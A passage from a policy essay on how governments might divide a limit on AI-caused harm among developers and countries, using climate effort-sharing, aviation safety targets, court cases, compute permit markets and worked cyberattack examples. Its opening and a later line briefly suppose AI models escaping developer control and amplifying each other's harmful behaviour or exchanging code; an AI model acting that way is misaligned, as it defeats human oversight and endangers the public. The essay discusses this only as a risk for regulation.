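This guarantee covers only the catastrophes that one developer's models can cause by themselves. Williams and colleagues suggest that if several models escaped human control, they might amplify each other's harmful behaviour or exchange code. A company that tests its own model in isolation would not find that risk, and no developer's share would include it.

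### Attackers who can switch models

In the invented case, company A stayed within its share of 4 billion dollars a year if no more than 10% of 40,000 attacks succeeded, at 1 million dollars each. Suppose B's and C's models also attract 40,000 attempts each, at the same success rate, and A then improves its safeguards until only 2% of attempts succeed. If criminals stay with the model they started with, the total falls from 12 billion dollars to 8.8 billion. If they can switch freely, A's criminals move to B and C, and the total stays at 12 billion:

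120,000 attempts × highest success rate available × 1 million dollars

Every attack now succeeds at the rate allowed by the model with the weakest safeguards. The companies' contributions overlap because the same criminals could use any of the three models, which makes it hard to attribute the damage to each company. In the earlier case where all three models allow a 10% success rate, the true total is 12 billion dollars, but neither of two ways of counting the contributions gives that sum. Compared with a world without AI, each model alone would enable all 12 billion, which makes 36 billion in all. Compared with a world in which the other two models are already available, each adds nothing.

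*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about whether they measure marginal risk against a pre-AI or a post-AI baseline, and recommends that they state which one they use.

Trading shares can increase the total damage. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle from traditional risk management, "globally at least equivalent", under which a risk may be acceptable if someone has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. Suppose A cuts its success rate to 5% and sells the unused half of its share to C, which then lets its own rate rise to 15%. If the criminals stayed evenly divided among the developers, the damage would be 2 + 4 + 6 = 12 billion dollars. But they all move to C, causing 18 billion dollars in damage.

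One rule for all three companies avoids this. If no model may let more than 10% of attacks succeed, the total cannot exceed 12 billion, whichever models the criminals choose. A fourth company could enter the market under the same rule without raising the total, as long as its model attracted no new criminals.

Real attackers can't switch models so easily. Williams and colleagues argue that a company can weaken its safeguards to the level of an equally capable rival without adding to misuse only if three conditions hold. Bad actors must know that the rival's model can help them, be able to switch to it with little effort, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely. A terrorist might choose a famous model over an obscure one that would be more useful. Switching from a model that runs on a company's servers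 to one that users must download and run themselves can also take skill and equipment.

These frictions give A's restraint some value. If a quarter of A's criminals would give up instead of switching, withdrawing the model prevents 1 billion dollars of damage. But the common rule can fail under the third condition. If criminals who combine two models succeed 15% of the time, the damage is again 18 billion dollars, even though each model passes the 10% test. A regulator would have to test models in combination or leave a margin for combined use.

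### Competition that raises every developer's risk

The sums so far treat each developer's risk as fixed. But a company that fears losing its lead may spend less time on testing, so a new developer can raise p for all of them. With three independent developers at 1% a year, the total is 3.0%. A fourth at 1% would bring it to 3.9% if nothing else changed. If the added competition pushed all four to 1.5%, the total would be 5.9%. About two-thirds of the increase from 3.0% would come from the higher risk per developer, and the rest from the newcomer's own 1%. A newcomer's success may also convince investors that others can catch up, and so bring in more competitors.

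Williams and colleagues fear that if one company abandons safety norms, the rest could quickly lower their safeguards in response. Some safety frameworks have allowed companies to do this, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that such provisions tie standards to industry practice instead of to an absolute level of risk. The fear can also be self-fulfilling, if each company relaxes its safeguards because it expects the others to.

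When a new developer's entry leads its rivals to hurry, a government can't divide the resulting risk into a share for each company. The rivals would not have hurried without the newcomer, but it isn't the only cause of their haste. A rule that binds all developers at the same time at least removes the advantage of skipping the precautions it covers.

### Whether a small effect on the total is an excuse

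David Krueger, an AI researcher and one of Clymer's co-authors, thinks people have come to justify risks that nobody should accept by reasoning that a developer does little wrong by going ahead if its own restraint would change little. He counts between three and ten leading developers, so each should be responsible for very roughly a third to a tenth of the total risk. If the total is an intolerable chance of human extinction, a tenth of it is probably intolerable too.

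A critic replied with a case in which the last developer's effect is much smaller. Three companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and each independently has an 80% chance of succeeding. The first company to succeed has a 10% chance of having built a safe system. A safe system would prevent later dangerous ones, and an unsafe one would kill everyone.

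| Companies trying | Chance that someone succeeds | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

If one of the three companies drops out, the chance that someone builds superintelligence falls only from 99.2% to 96%, and the chance of catastrophe falls by 2.9 percentage points. Krueger accepted that his estimate was too simple and works better for small risks. He added that correlated failures would also make a single developer's effect smaller than he had suggested. A reduction of 2.9 points is small compared with the 89% chance of catastrophe, but in a world of 8 billion people it amounts to about 230 million expected deaths.

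Krueger also appeals to ordinary morality. If a careless laboratory has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, its work does not become acceptable when it learns that another laboratory is just as careless. The analogy is good but imperfect, since Williams and colleagues note that people in biosecurity occasionally do consider work on a virus more acceptable because several laboratories already hold it, though under strict regulation.

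Krueger has better support in the law. Williams and colleagues imagine someone who works at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

Another reply to Krueger is that developers believe they improve the odds, and do not usually defend their work by saying that they add only a little risk. This could be true even on the critic's own numbers. Suppose two companies are already racing, each with a 10% chance of making its system safe, and a third with a 50% chance is deciding whether to join. If it joins, it has a one in three chance of being first whenever someone succeeds, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 86.4% to about 76%. Joining reduces the danger as long as the newcomer's chance of making its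 system safe is above about 19%, nearly twice that of its rivals.

That is a serious argument, but it depends on the newcomer judging its own safety correctly and on its arrival not making the others hurry. It also treats the other two companies' behaviour as fixed. Krueger says he is criticising the use of marginal risk as an accepted standard more than any one developer's motives, and his case is much stronger as a criticism of the standard. A government can restrain all three companies at once and remove the whole 89 points. If it judged each company by its marginal effect instead, the three figures would add up to less than 9 points, and more than 80 points of risk would not be attributed to any company.

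Krueger points out that when the danger from a single project is this high, even a selfish company has no reason to go first. He compares the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which each player prefers to cooperate if the others do. Assurance that the others will hold back would then matter more than punishment. If the companies think the danger is low, or that winning is worth the risk, each may want to go ahead even if the others stop, and assurance won't be enough.

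### Using shares and common rules together

The same model can give bad medical advice, help criminals and escape its developer's control, so a government may need to split its limit by type of risk before it divides anything among companies. Suppose it reserves 6 billion of the 12 billion dollars for cyberattacks. With 120,000 attempts and free switching, every company must then keep the success rate at or below 5%:

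120,000 attempts × 0.05 × 1 million dollars = 6 billion dollars

The government can divide the other 6 billion into shares for harms that grow with the number of users each company has. Companies could trade these shares safely, because a reduction at A would make up for an increase at C.

Dividing the limit into shares also works for independent catastrophic accidents, though the shares would be probabilities instead of dollar amounts, and the government would have to shrink them whenever another developer entered. Common rules on testing and release make more sense where models might interact after escaping, or where competition is the main danger, because no company's share would account for the risk.

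Deciding how much of the limit to reserve for each type of harm is partly a moral choice, because it means weighing different harms against each other. Ziosi and colleagues also find it unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable.

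## Dividing the limit among countries and companies

Once a government knows which part of its limit it can divide, it needs a rule for dividing that part. Climate researchers call this problem effort sharing and have worked on it since the 1990s. Any rule whose shares add up to the limit is adequate if everyone keeps to their share, but the rules differ in who has to give something up, so a government cannot choose one by arithmetic alone.

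### The main rules in climate policy

The simplest rule gives every person an equal share. A country with 4% of the world's people may emit 4% of the carbon dioxide that the world can still emit without exceeding its limit, because everyone has the same claim to the atmosphere.

Another rule, grandfathering, divides the limit in proportion to past emissions. A country that produced 15% of emissions in a base year gets 15% of what remains. The usual defence is that people have built their economies around their existing emissions. Robiou du Pont, Dekker and colleagues (2025) report in *Effect of discontinuous fair-share emissions allocations immediately based on equity* that critics find no ethical basis for the rule and that it penalises the poorest countries. The rule persists partly because the pledges of many high-emitting countries fit no other rule.

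A responsibility rule subtracts a country's past emissions from its allowance, so countries that industrialised early can end up below zero. Some versions give older emissions less weight, because factories once had dirtier technology and some of the gas has since left the atmosphere.

Under an ability-to-pay rule, richer countries make deeper cuts, though the cuts can rise only slowly with income. In one version, a country with twice the world's average income per person must cut its emissions by 12.6% when the average cut is 10%. *Sharing the effort of the European Green Deal among countries* points out that the principle leaves out who caused the problem.

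Governments can also auction permits, as the European Union does for some companies in its carbon market. The public then gets paid for a scarce resource, and officials don't have to judge who deserves it. Countries have not used auctions to divide the world's emissions among themselves, probably because the richest could buy most of the permits.

### How far one country's share can move

*Implications of various effort-sharing approaches for national carbon budgets and emission pathways* (Van den Berg, 2019) applies most of these rules to the same limit, a world budget of roughly 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for 2011 to 2100. That budget gives a better than two in three chance of keeping warming below 2°C.

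Grandfathering gives the United States a budget of about 160 billion tonnes, or 30 years of emissions at the 2010 rate. A rule that combines responsibility with ability to pay gives it a budget below −300 billion tonnes. The two results differ by over 40% of the global budget. With a negative budget, the United States would have to stop emitting and pay for cuts or carbon removal elsewhere.

Even when everyone agrees on a rule, its details can change the result greatly. Under the combined rule, counting responsibility from 1990 instead of 1850 gives the United States and the EU about 90 to 100 billion tonnes more and China 95 billion less. Using yearly emissions paths instead of a single budget changes the US figure from −300 billion to −150 billion tonnes. Van den Berg's co-authors, who come from many countries, rarely agreed on such settings in a questionnaire, so the study uses the most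 popular answers as defaults.

The choice of rule matters most for countries whose income or emissions per person are far from the world average. The rules give more similar results for Brazil, China and Russia than for the United States, Japan or India.

Anyone who wants a particular answer can therefore probably find a respectable method that produces it. Dekker, Hof and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the black box of fair national emissions targets*, warn of such cherry-picking and separate the scientific uncertainties from the political and ethical choices. They find that ethical choices substantially affect countries' allowances in the short run. Their estimates of the money that would have to cross borders in 2030 range from 0.5 to 7.4 trillion dollars. Van den Berg also offers the results as material for negotiations and warns against reading them as targets calculated from the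 top down.

A less obvious choice is where each country's path begins. Most studies start from current emissions and let them fall towards a fair level. Suppose a study in 2020 assumes that a country's emissions will fall steadily from 100 to 40 by 2040, which puts its 2030 target at 70. If emissions instead stay at 100 for five years, a new study that starts from there and keeps the same 2040 level will raise the 2030 target to 80.

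Robiou du Pont and colleagues argue that this rewards delay, so they start every country at its fair level immediately. The United States, Canada and Australia then have negative allocations before 2035. No country could cut its own emissions that fast, but these three could pay for cuts elsewhere. A government that recalculated AI developers' shares every year from their latest figures would also reward delay.

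### How aviation reaches one in a billion

Aviation regulators had an easier problem, because they were dividing a limit among the parts of one aircraft. *AMJ 25.1309*, European guidance on the design of large aircraft, starts from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. About 10% of those accidents came from the aircraft's systems, such as its hydraulics and flight controls, so the limit for all systems combined is about one serious accident per ten million flight hours.

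To give engineers a figure for each danger, regulators divide again. They assume that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions, meaning faults or combinations of faults, that could cause a fatal accident. The International Federation of Airworthiness sets out this second step:

1 in 1 million × 0.10 = 1 in 10 million per flight hour for all systems

1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in 1 billion per flight hour for each failure condition

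MathPages' *Normalized Average Probability* derives the same figure from a draft American circular, under which each failure condition should have less than a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe in 10 million flight hours. If flights last ten hours, those hours make up a million flights, so the chance per flight must be below 1 in 100 million. Dividing by ten hours gives 1 in a billion per hour.

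The figure of 100 is an assumption. A new aircraft with 200 such failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have twice the intended accident rate even though every part complied. The method also leaves 90% of the historical accident rate to causes outside the aircraft's systems, which the one-in-a-billion figure does not control.

Dividing a risk limit equally causes little argument in aviation because a single manufacturer is responsible for the whole aircraft, so a stricter limit for the brakes than for the rudder gives no competitor an advantage. An AI developer could similarly divide its own share among the ways its model might cause harm. But dividing the limit equally among developers would determine which products each is allowed to sell.

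European regulators don't rely on the number alone, either. In their guidance, they tell designers to combine several protections, such as backup systems and ways to keep one failure from causing others, because one protection is seldom enough. An AI developer's share of the risk limit could likewise be combined with rules on testing and security, which would still give some protection if the risk estimate turned out to be wrong.

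### What courts have done with fair shares

Climate campaigners have asked judges to turn shares into legal duties. Robiou du Pont and colleagues note that courts now use effort-sharing studies to assess national targets. Judges have been much more willing to say that a party must do its part than to specify the size of that part.

In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Switzerland in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, a case brought by an association of older Swiss women. It found that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life, partly because it had not quantified its limits on national emissions through a carbon budget or an equivalent method. Switzerland had argued that no established method existed for calculating a country's carbon budget. The court did not accept this as an excuse, but it didn't choose a method or set a figure.

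In a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice said that countries have limited discretion over their pledges under the Paris Agreement. Each pledge must reflect the country's highest possible ambition, and together the pledges must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. A country that breaches its duties may owe reparations. The opinion is not binding, and it gives no formula for deciding which country has fallen short when the pledges together would allow too much warming.

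Dividing a limit among companies is even harder than dividing it among countries. In 2021 a district court in The Hague ordered the oil company Shell to cut its net emissions by 45% between 2019 and 2030, in a case brought by the Dutch environmental group Milieudefensie. The order included emissions from customers who burn Shell's fuel. The court took the percentage from global emissions pathways and applied it to one company.

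The appeal court overturned the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions but imposed no percentage. The judges found too little scientific agreement to set a figure for the customer emissions of an individual oil and gas company. They also doubted that the order would help the climate, because Shell could comply by giving up part of its fuel trade, leaving other suppliers to serve the same customers. Milieudefensie took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court in February 2025.

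The judges' second reason applies to AI too, since attackers may be able to switch models. A court that ordered one developer to halve its expected harm would have to ask how much of that harm would shift to its competitors' models.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They derive it from the right to life and from the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delay when the harm may be irreversible. Courts that accepted this argument would establish that states must act, but would still need a way to decide how much each state, and each company in it, has to do.

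Legislators can settle how to divide the limit more easily, because they can bargain. The EU has used income per person to divide emissions cuts among its member states, but Robiou du Pont and colleagues point out that the EU doesn't use this principle to set its own target towards the rest of the world.

### Science-based targets for companies

Many companies set climate targets before a court or a law requires them to. The Science Based Targets initiative, which four organisations including the World Resources Institute and WWF founded in 2015, checks whether these targets match the Paris goals. Under its best-known method, every company cuts its emissions by the same percentage, at least 4.2% of the base-year amount each year for a 1.5°C target. At that rate, a company that emits 10 million tonnes a year would emit 5.8 million after ten years, and one that emits 1 million would emit 580,000.

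For industries such as steel and electricity, the initiative also has a method based on emissions per unit of output. Companies in an industry converge on the same level by 2050, so the dirtiest producers have to improve the most.

Critics say the equal percentage cut is a form of grandfathering. If two companies make the same product and had equal emissions until one halved its own, the other gets twice the allowance. The targets also don't necessarily add up to the world's budget. A company that halves its emissions per tonne of steel but triples its output emits 50% more, and new companies add emissions that existing companies' targets don't account for. Some critics also object that the initiative has both written the standards and charged companies for checking their targets.

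Scientists can estimate roughly how much the world may emit for a given chance of staying below 1.5°C, but requiring everyone to cut emissions by the same percentage is an ethical and practical choice. "Science-based" is therefore a generous label for this way of dividing the limit. AI developers could easily adopt a similar label for a rule requiring each of them to cut its risk by the same percentage, which would favor those that have done least so far.

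### Ten billion dollars among five developers

Suppose a government limits the added expected harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks to 10 billion dollars a year. It has to divide that limit among five developers, V, W, X, Y and Z, which have 40%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5% of all usage. For simplicity, suppose also that criminals do not switch between models, so the total harm is the sum of the harms from each developer's models.

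Equal division allows each developer 2 billion dollars of expected harm. Division by usage allows them 4 billion, 2.5 billion, 2 billion, 1 billion and 0.5 billion. If there are a billion users in all, the equal shares let V cause 5 dollars of expected harm per user and Z cause 40 dollars, so Z's model could be eight times as dangerous per user as V's and still comply. Under the usage rule, every developer may cause 10 dollars of expected harm per user.

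Bornstein and Bedi (2026) make a similar case against equal allowances in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, which proposes a limit on the electricity that AI uses. They think it would be unfair to give OpenAI, with its hundreds of millions of users, the same allowance as a small company such as Harvey AI, because OpenAI might have to turn users away.

The other rules require more information. Suppose the five developers now cause 3 billion, 6 billion, 3 billion, 2 billion and 1 billion dollars of expected harm a year. Their total is 15 billion, so they must cut 5 billion between them to meet the limit of 10 billion. V is large and careful, while W is careless. The responsibility column allows each developer the same total harm over last year and next year. The combined total for both years is 25 billion, so each developer's allowance for next year is 5 billion minus the harm it caused last year. The ability-to-pay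 column divides the 5 billion cut in proportion to revenue, which is assumed here to be proportional to usage.

| Developer | Harm now | Equal shares | By usage | By past harm | By responsibility | By ability to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| W | 6 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 | −1 | 4.75 |
| X | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Y | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Z | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.75 |
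| Total (billions of dollars a year) | 15 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Equal shares favour small developers such as Z, which could double its harm. Dividing by usage favours V, which gets room to grow because it has many users and does little harm to the world per user. Dividing by past harm favours W, the most dangerous developer, which keeps the largest share.

The responsibility rule favours Y and Z, which have done little harm so far, and gives W a share of −1 billion dollars. W can't undo last year's cyberattacks the way a country with a negative carbon budget can remove carbon dioxide from the air. It would have to withdraw its model and pay for enough defences to prevent a billion dollars of harm caused by other developers, and a regulator would find it hard to verify that this harm had been prevented.

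Under the ability-to-pay rule, V must cut its harm by two-thirds because it is rich, even though it already causes the least harm per user, while W can stay almost as dangerous as before. In climate policy, rich countries often have high emissions, so dividing cuts by wealth and dividing them by emissions tend to give similar results. Among AI developers, wealth and harm may not be linked in this way. The rule seems better suited to dividing shared costs, such as inspections, than to dividing the permitted harm.

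An auction would favour developers that earn the most per dollar of expected harm, and those whose investors are willing to accept losses for years. Its one clear advantage over the free shares is that W would have to pay for its carelessness from the start.

X is average in every respect, so it gets 2 billion dollars whichever free rule the government picks. It would have little reason to care about the choice, like the countries near the world average in van den Berg's study.

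For harms that grow with the number of users, dividing by usage is probably the most sensible of these rules. It doesn't reward developers for having been dangerous, but it does reward growth, so a developer could give its model away to raise its share. The government would also have to decide whether a million short questions count as much as a million hours of programming.

### Dividing among countries first

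An international agreement might give each country a share of the limit and let its government divide that share among its companies. If V, W and X are American, they cause 12 of the 15 billion dollars of harm, so grandfathering gives the United States 80% of the limit, or 8 billion dollars. Equal shares per person give it about 4%, or 0.4 billion, and give India about 1.8 billion. Under the per-person rule, American developers would have to buy most of the allowance they need from countries with few developers of their own.

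The argument for equal shares per person is weaker for AI than for carbon. Van den Berg describes it as an equal claim to a global collective good. Room in the atmosphere fits that description fairly well, because everyone needs energy and nobody made the air, but permission to expose other people to cyberattacks does not. People may want the benefits that come with the risk, but an Indian citizen can get them from an American model without any Indian company using a share. Equality could just as well mean that nobody should face more than a certain risk, wherever the developers are.

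Dividing the limit among countries also requires a rule for deciding which country each harm counts against. If criminals in one country use a model from a second country, running in a data centre in a third, any of the three could count as the source. Climate negotiators normally count emissions where they occur. Robiou du Pont and colleagues mention other methods. Counting emissions by consumption would mean stricter shares for Switzerland and Japan, and counting them by fossil fuel extraction would mean stricter shares for Norway and Australia. For AI, assigning harm to the developer's home country makes most sense if the aim is to change how companies build models, since that country's government has the most power over them.

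### Risk-weighted compute permits

A government could also make the shares tradable. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes a market in permits for training compute. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, cap their total compute over a period, and require developers to hold permits for the compute they use. Unlike the treaty caps, this would limit the total across all such runs.

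Independent evaluators would then adjust each developer's obligation with a risk multiplier. For a training run of 10^26 operations, for example, a developer with strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.5 would need permits for 5 × 10^25 operations, while one with weak safeguards and a multiplier of 2 would need permits for 2 × 10^26, four times as many. Developers would therefore save money directly by improving their safeguards. Random audits and rising penalties would discourage cheating, and auction revenue could pay for auditors in countries that have none.

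Christoph chooses compute mainly because companies already measure it and charge for it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) adds that regulators can know the amount before a developer trains or releases a model, but calls the link between compute and risk disputed. Koessler and colleagues consider compute an even worse measure of risk than capability.

The multiplier is supposed to correct this, but it requires somebody to judge how dangerous a model is, often before it exists, which is the problem that compute was meant to avoid. With a cap of 10^27 permits, developers could perform 2 × 10^27 operations if every model had a multiplier of 0.5, but only a quarter of that if every model had a multiplier of 2. If evaluators underestimate the danger, developers can perform more operations without any decision to raise the cap. Christoph compares the multipliers to rules requiring banks to hold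 more capital against riskier assets. But before the 2008 financial crisis, banks held too little capital against mortgage securities that had low risk weights, so the comparison is less reassuring than he intends.

Christoph concedes that compute isn't the same as harm, that developers might split their work into runs too small to need permits, and that governments could misuse the monitoring. He also notes that European regulators at first issued too many carbon permits and prices crashed, though emissions under the scheme have since fallen by roughly 47%. An AI permit market that made the same mistake might have less time to correct it.

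Training permits also don't cover what happens after training. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that risk increasingly comes from the software around a model and the computing power used to run it. A developer could train a modest model within its permits, then make it much more capable by letting it work longer on each task.

### What trading does to the division

Bornstein and Bedi's model helps to show why companies would fight over free permits. In the model, a company gains from computing, but each extra operation helps less than the one before. An operation costs a to run, and a permit for it costs b. The letter k describes how quickly performance improves with more computing. The best number of operations for the company is:

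without permits: (k ÷ a)^(1/(k+1))

with permits: (k ÷ (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

If k is 1 and a permit costs three times as much as running the operation, the company does half as much computing. The number of free permits it received does not appear in the formula. A company with many permits can sell the ones it doesn't need, and a company with few can buy more, but both face the same price for one more operation. The division rule therefore affects how much money each company ends up with, but not how much computing it does.

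This holds only if companies can always trade at a known price and cannot affect their own allocation. The proposal itself breaks the second condition. It hands out free permits according to each company's output, multiplied by an efficiency benchmark and an adjustment factor:

permits = output × benchmark × adjustment factor

Bornstein and Bedi choose free permits and leave output uncapped because they fear that companies would otherwise move abroad. But a company that computes more then receives more permits, so the total number of permits grows with the industry unless the regulator keeps lowering the benchmark. In the cyber example, a benchmark of 10 dollars of harm per user keeps total harm within the limit if there are a billion users, but allows 20 billion dollars of harm if there are two billion users.

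The plan covers only the computing that answers users' requests, not training, and aims to save energy and help smaller companies compete. To limit danger, it would need to use a different unit and stop letting companies save unused permits for later. If the five developers used half of their 10 billion dollar limit one year and saved the rest, they could cause 15 billion dollars of harm the next. Saving permits is less of a problem in climate policy, because warming depends mostly on total emissions over many years.

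Such a market, like any trade in shares, would work much better for harms that grow with ordinary use than for misuse by attackers who can switch models.

Permits could go to the public instead of to companies. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) includes state-issued compute permits in its survey of policies for spreading the gains from AI. If every resident got an equal number of permits and could sell them, developers would have to buy them from the public. The equal split would determine who profits from the permits, but not which developers may operate.

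### What to keep back for newcomers and open-weight models

If a government divides a limit of 10 billion dollars equally among five existing developers, a sixth company gets nothing. Giving it 2 billion as well would raise the total to 12 billion. Giving all six about 1.67 billion would keep the total at 10 billion, but the first five would have invested on the assumption that they had 2 billion each. Rules based on past figures are especially hard on newcomers, which have none. The EU's carbon market deals with this by reserving some permits for new entrants.

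Christoph does not include such a reserve. He would let newcomers buy permits, which works if permits are for sale at a price they can afford. But a large developer might keep spare permits to stop rivals from getting them. A reserve that expires each year, with limits on how many permits one company may hold, would make this hoarding harder.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, need a different kind of reserve. Their developers can't withdraw them after release or reliably count their users, and other people can remove their safeguards. The harm from open-weight models already released has to be subtracted from the limit before the rest is divided, because no duty on a developer can now prevent it. A national government also has to subtract the harm from models made by foreign companies it can't regulate.

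Suppose the government sets aside 2 billion dollars of the limit for models that are already beyond control and 1 billion for newcomers, leaving 7 billion for the five developers to divide. Equal shares fall to 1.4 billion each, and usage shares fall to 2.8 billion, 1.75 billion, 1.4 billion, 0.7 billion and 0.35 billion. If the uncontrolled models cause 5 billion dollars of harm instead of 2 billion, the total can reach 13 billion even if every developer complies.

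For a new open-weight model, the government could count the expected harm against the developer's share for as long as people are likely to use the model. If each release adds 500 million dollars of expected harm a year for four years, a developer that releases one every year would use 2 billion dollars of its share a year by the fourth year, unless the newer models replaced the older ones. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can end the harm from continued access by switching the model off, and would then get that part of its share back, so this method favours closed models. Supporters of open models could fairly answer that the method counts only harm, although researchers and defenders also use the models to find and repair weaknesses. The government could subtract the harm from the attacks this prevents, if someone can estimate it, but it should then do the same for closed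 models.

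## Turning a company's share into capability thresholds

Suppose a government gives a developer a share of 2 billion dollars a year in added damage from cyberattacks, as in the example of equal division among five developers. The developer's engineers can test whether a model finds software flaws or writes working malware, but they can't measure future damage in a laboratory, so someone has to work out which test results mean that the model would use up the share.

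In the process Koessler and colleagues set out, a government or company first defines the risk threshold, which here is the company's share. It then builds risk models for the main ways an AI model could cause harm. From these it works out the capability threshold, which is the level of ability beyond which the risk would exceed the risk threshold, and the safeguards that would bring the risk back down. Ideally the risk models would cover every path to harm, but this is extremely difficult for a general-purpose technology, so Koessler and colleagues would start with a few important scenarios.

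In 2024, companies were mostly asking whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that was. Koessler and colleagues warned that year that this can make thresholds too strict, for example when the people who would misuse a model have no access to it. It could also make them too loose if a modest ability would help a very large number of criminals.

### A threshold for 2 billion dollars

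Say that criminals already launch 100,000 attacks of a certain kind each year, that 2% succeed, and that each success costs the victim 1 million dollars:

100,000 attacks × 0.02 × 1 million dollars = 2 billion dollars a year

This damage happens without the developer's model, so it doesn't count against the share. The share allows another 2 billion, which brings the permitted total to 4 billion. If the model changes only the success rate, and criminals don't switch between models, the developer uses up its share when 4% of attacks succeed:

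100,000 attacks × 0.04 × 1 million dollars = 4 billion dollars a year

A capable model may also make attacks cheaper, so that criminals launch more of them. If the number rises by half, the share runs out at a success rate of about 2.7%:

150,000 attacks × 0.0267 × 1 million dollars = 4 billion dollars a year

The developer could instead restrict access, perhaps to customers whose identity it has checked. If this halves the added harm, the developer can release a model that would have added 4 billion dollars under open access. The threshold is then 6%:

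0.5 × (100,000 attacks × 0.06 × 1 million dollars − 2 billion dollars) = 2 billion dollars a year

If attacks rise by half and the developer restricts access, the threshold is 4% again. One formula covers all these cases, with a multiplier of 1 for open access and 0.5 for the restricted kind:

threshold = (existing harm + share ÷ access multiplier) ÷ (attacks × harm per success)

The same model can therefore comply or fail to comply, depending on who may use it and what criminals are doing. A government that wrote "4%" into a rule without these conditions would be setting in law the number most likely to change.

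### Pairing each ability with a safeguard

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* turns this into rules with two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator, such as a model's score on a hacking test, tracks the danger. A key control indicator, such as the number of times a month that users get around the safeguards, tracks how well the safeguards work. The developer sets rules that if the model reaches a certain score, the safeguards must reach a certain level.

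In the paper's fictional example, a developer must meet level 3 on a scale of security against theft once its model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Meeting that level keeps the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%.

Fixing any two of the limit, the model's ability and the strength of the safeguards determines the third. In the worked example, a model that raised the success rate to 10% would add 8 billion dollars of harm under open access, so safeguards would have to remove three-quarters of it. At 22%, the model would add 20 billion dollars of harm, and safeguards would have to remove nine-tenths. A developer whose best safeguards remove only half must keep the success rate at or below 6%. According to the paper, developers are likely to be in this position often, because few safeguards exist for the gravest risks. Under the paper's proposal, a developer whose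 safeguards can't reach the required level would halt development until they can.

Dividing the share among several types of harm lowers each threshold. If the developer reserved $500 million of its $2 billion share for a different type of cyberattack, the threshold in the worked example would fall from 4% to 3.5%.

Developers can do most of this work before the final training run, since they can roughly predict a model's abilities from the computing power they plan to use. The paper recommends starting then because commercial pressure to weaken a safeguard grows as the release date approaches. It also recommends that developers watch for changes outside the company, such as growing criminal use of AI.

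### From a success rate to a test score

Nobody can run 100,000 real attacks to see whether a model raises the success rate to 4%. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate such figures in six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method. For cyberattacks this gives 560 combinations, most of which they discard as rare, unrealistic or less affected by AI.
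2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate each of these without AI, using past incidents and expert review.
4. Choose tests that indicate how much a model could help.
5. Ask experts how a model with a given test result would change each estimate.
6. Combine the estimates in a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and calculates the damage each time.

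The result is a range of outcomes with probabilities, such as a 10% chance of more than 3 billion dollars in damage.

Splitting an attack into stages matters because the chances multiply. Suppose criminals have a 40% chance of getting into a network, a 50% chance of then running their software, a 50% chance of spreading through the network and a 20% chance of extorting a payment:

0.40 × 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 2%

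A model that doubles the chance of success at any one stage doubles the total and uses up the developer's whole share. So does a model that raises the chance at every stage by about 19% of its original value, even though no test of a single skill would show an alarming increase. The chances combine differently when criminals have alternative routes. If a fake email has a 20% chance of getting them in, a software flaw has a 25% chance, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.80 × 0.75, or 40%.

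The fifth step connects the risk to a test. Experts assume that a given test task is the hardest one a model can solve more than nine times out of ten. They then estimate, for instance, how often a criminal group with that model would succeed at a particular stage. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the true value lies between the two. The experts discuss and revise their answers, and they repeat this process for about five tasks of increasing difficulty.

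For the worked example, the combined results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Hardest task the model solves reliably | Success rate, best guess | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2.2% | 2% to 3% |
| Medium | 3% | 2% to 5% |
| Hard | 5% | 2.5% to 12% |

A developer that uses the best guess will set its 4% threshold between the medium and hard tasks. One that uses the top of the range will set it between the easy and medium tasks, and will have to add safeguards much sooner.

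### How far to trust the experts

There is some evidence that experts can do this. Murray and colleagues asked a cybersecurity specialist to review twelve of their estimates for attacks without AI, three of which they had secretly falsified. The specialist objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one person checking figures for attacks that have a long record.

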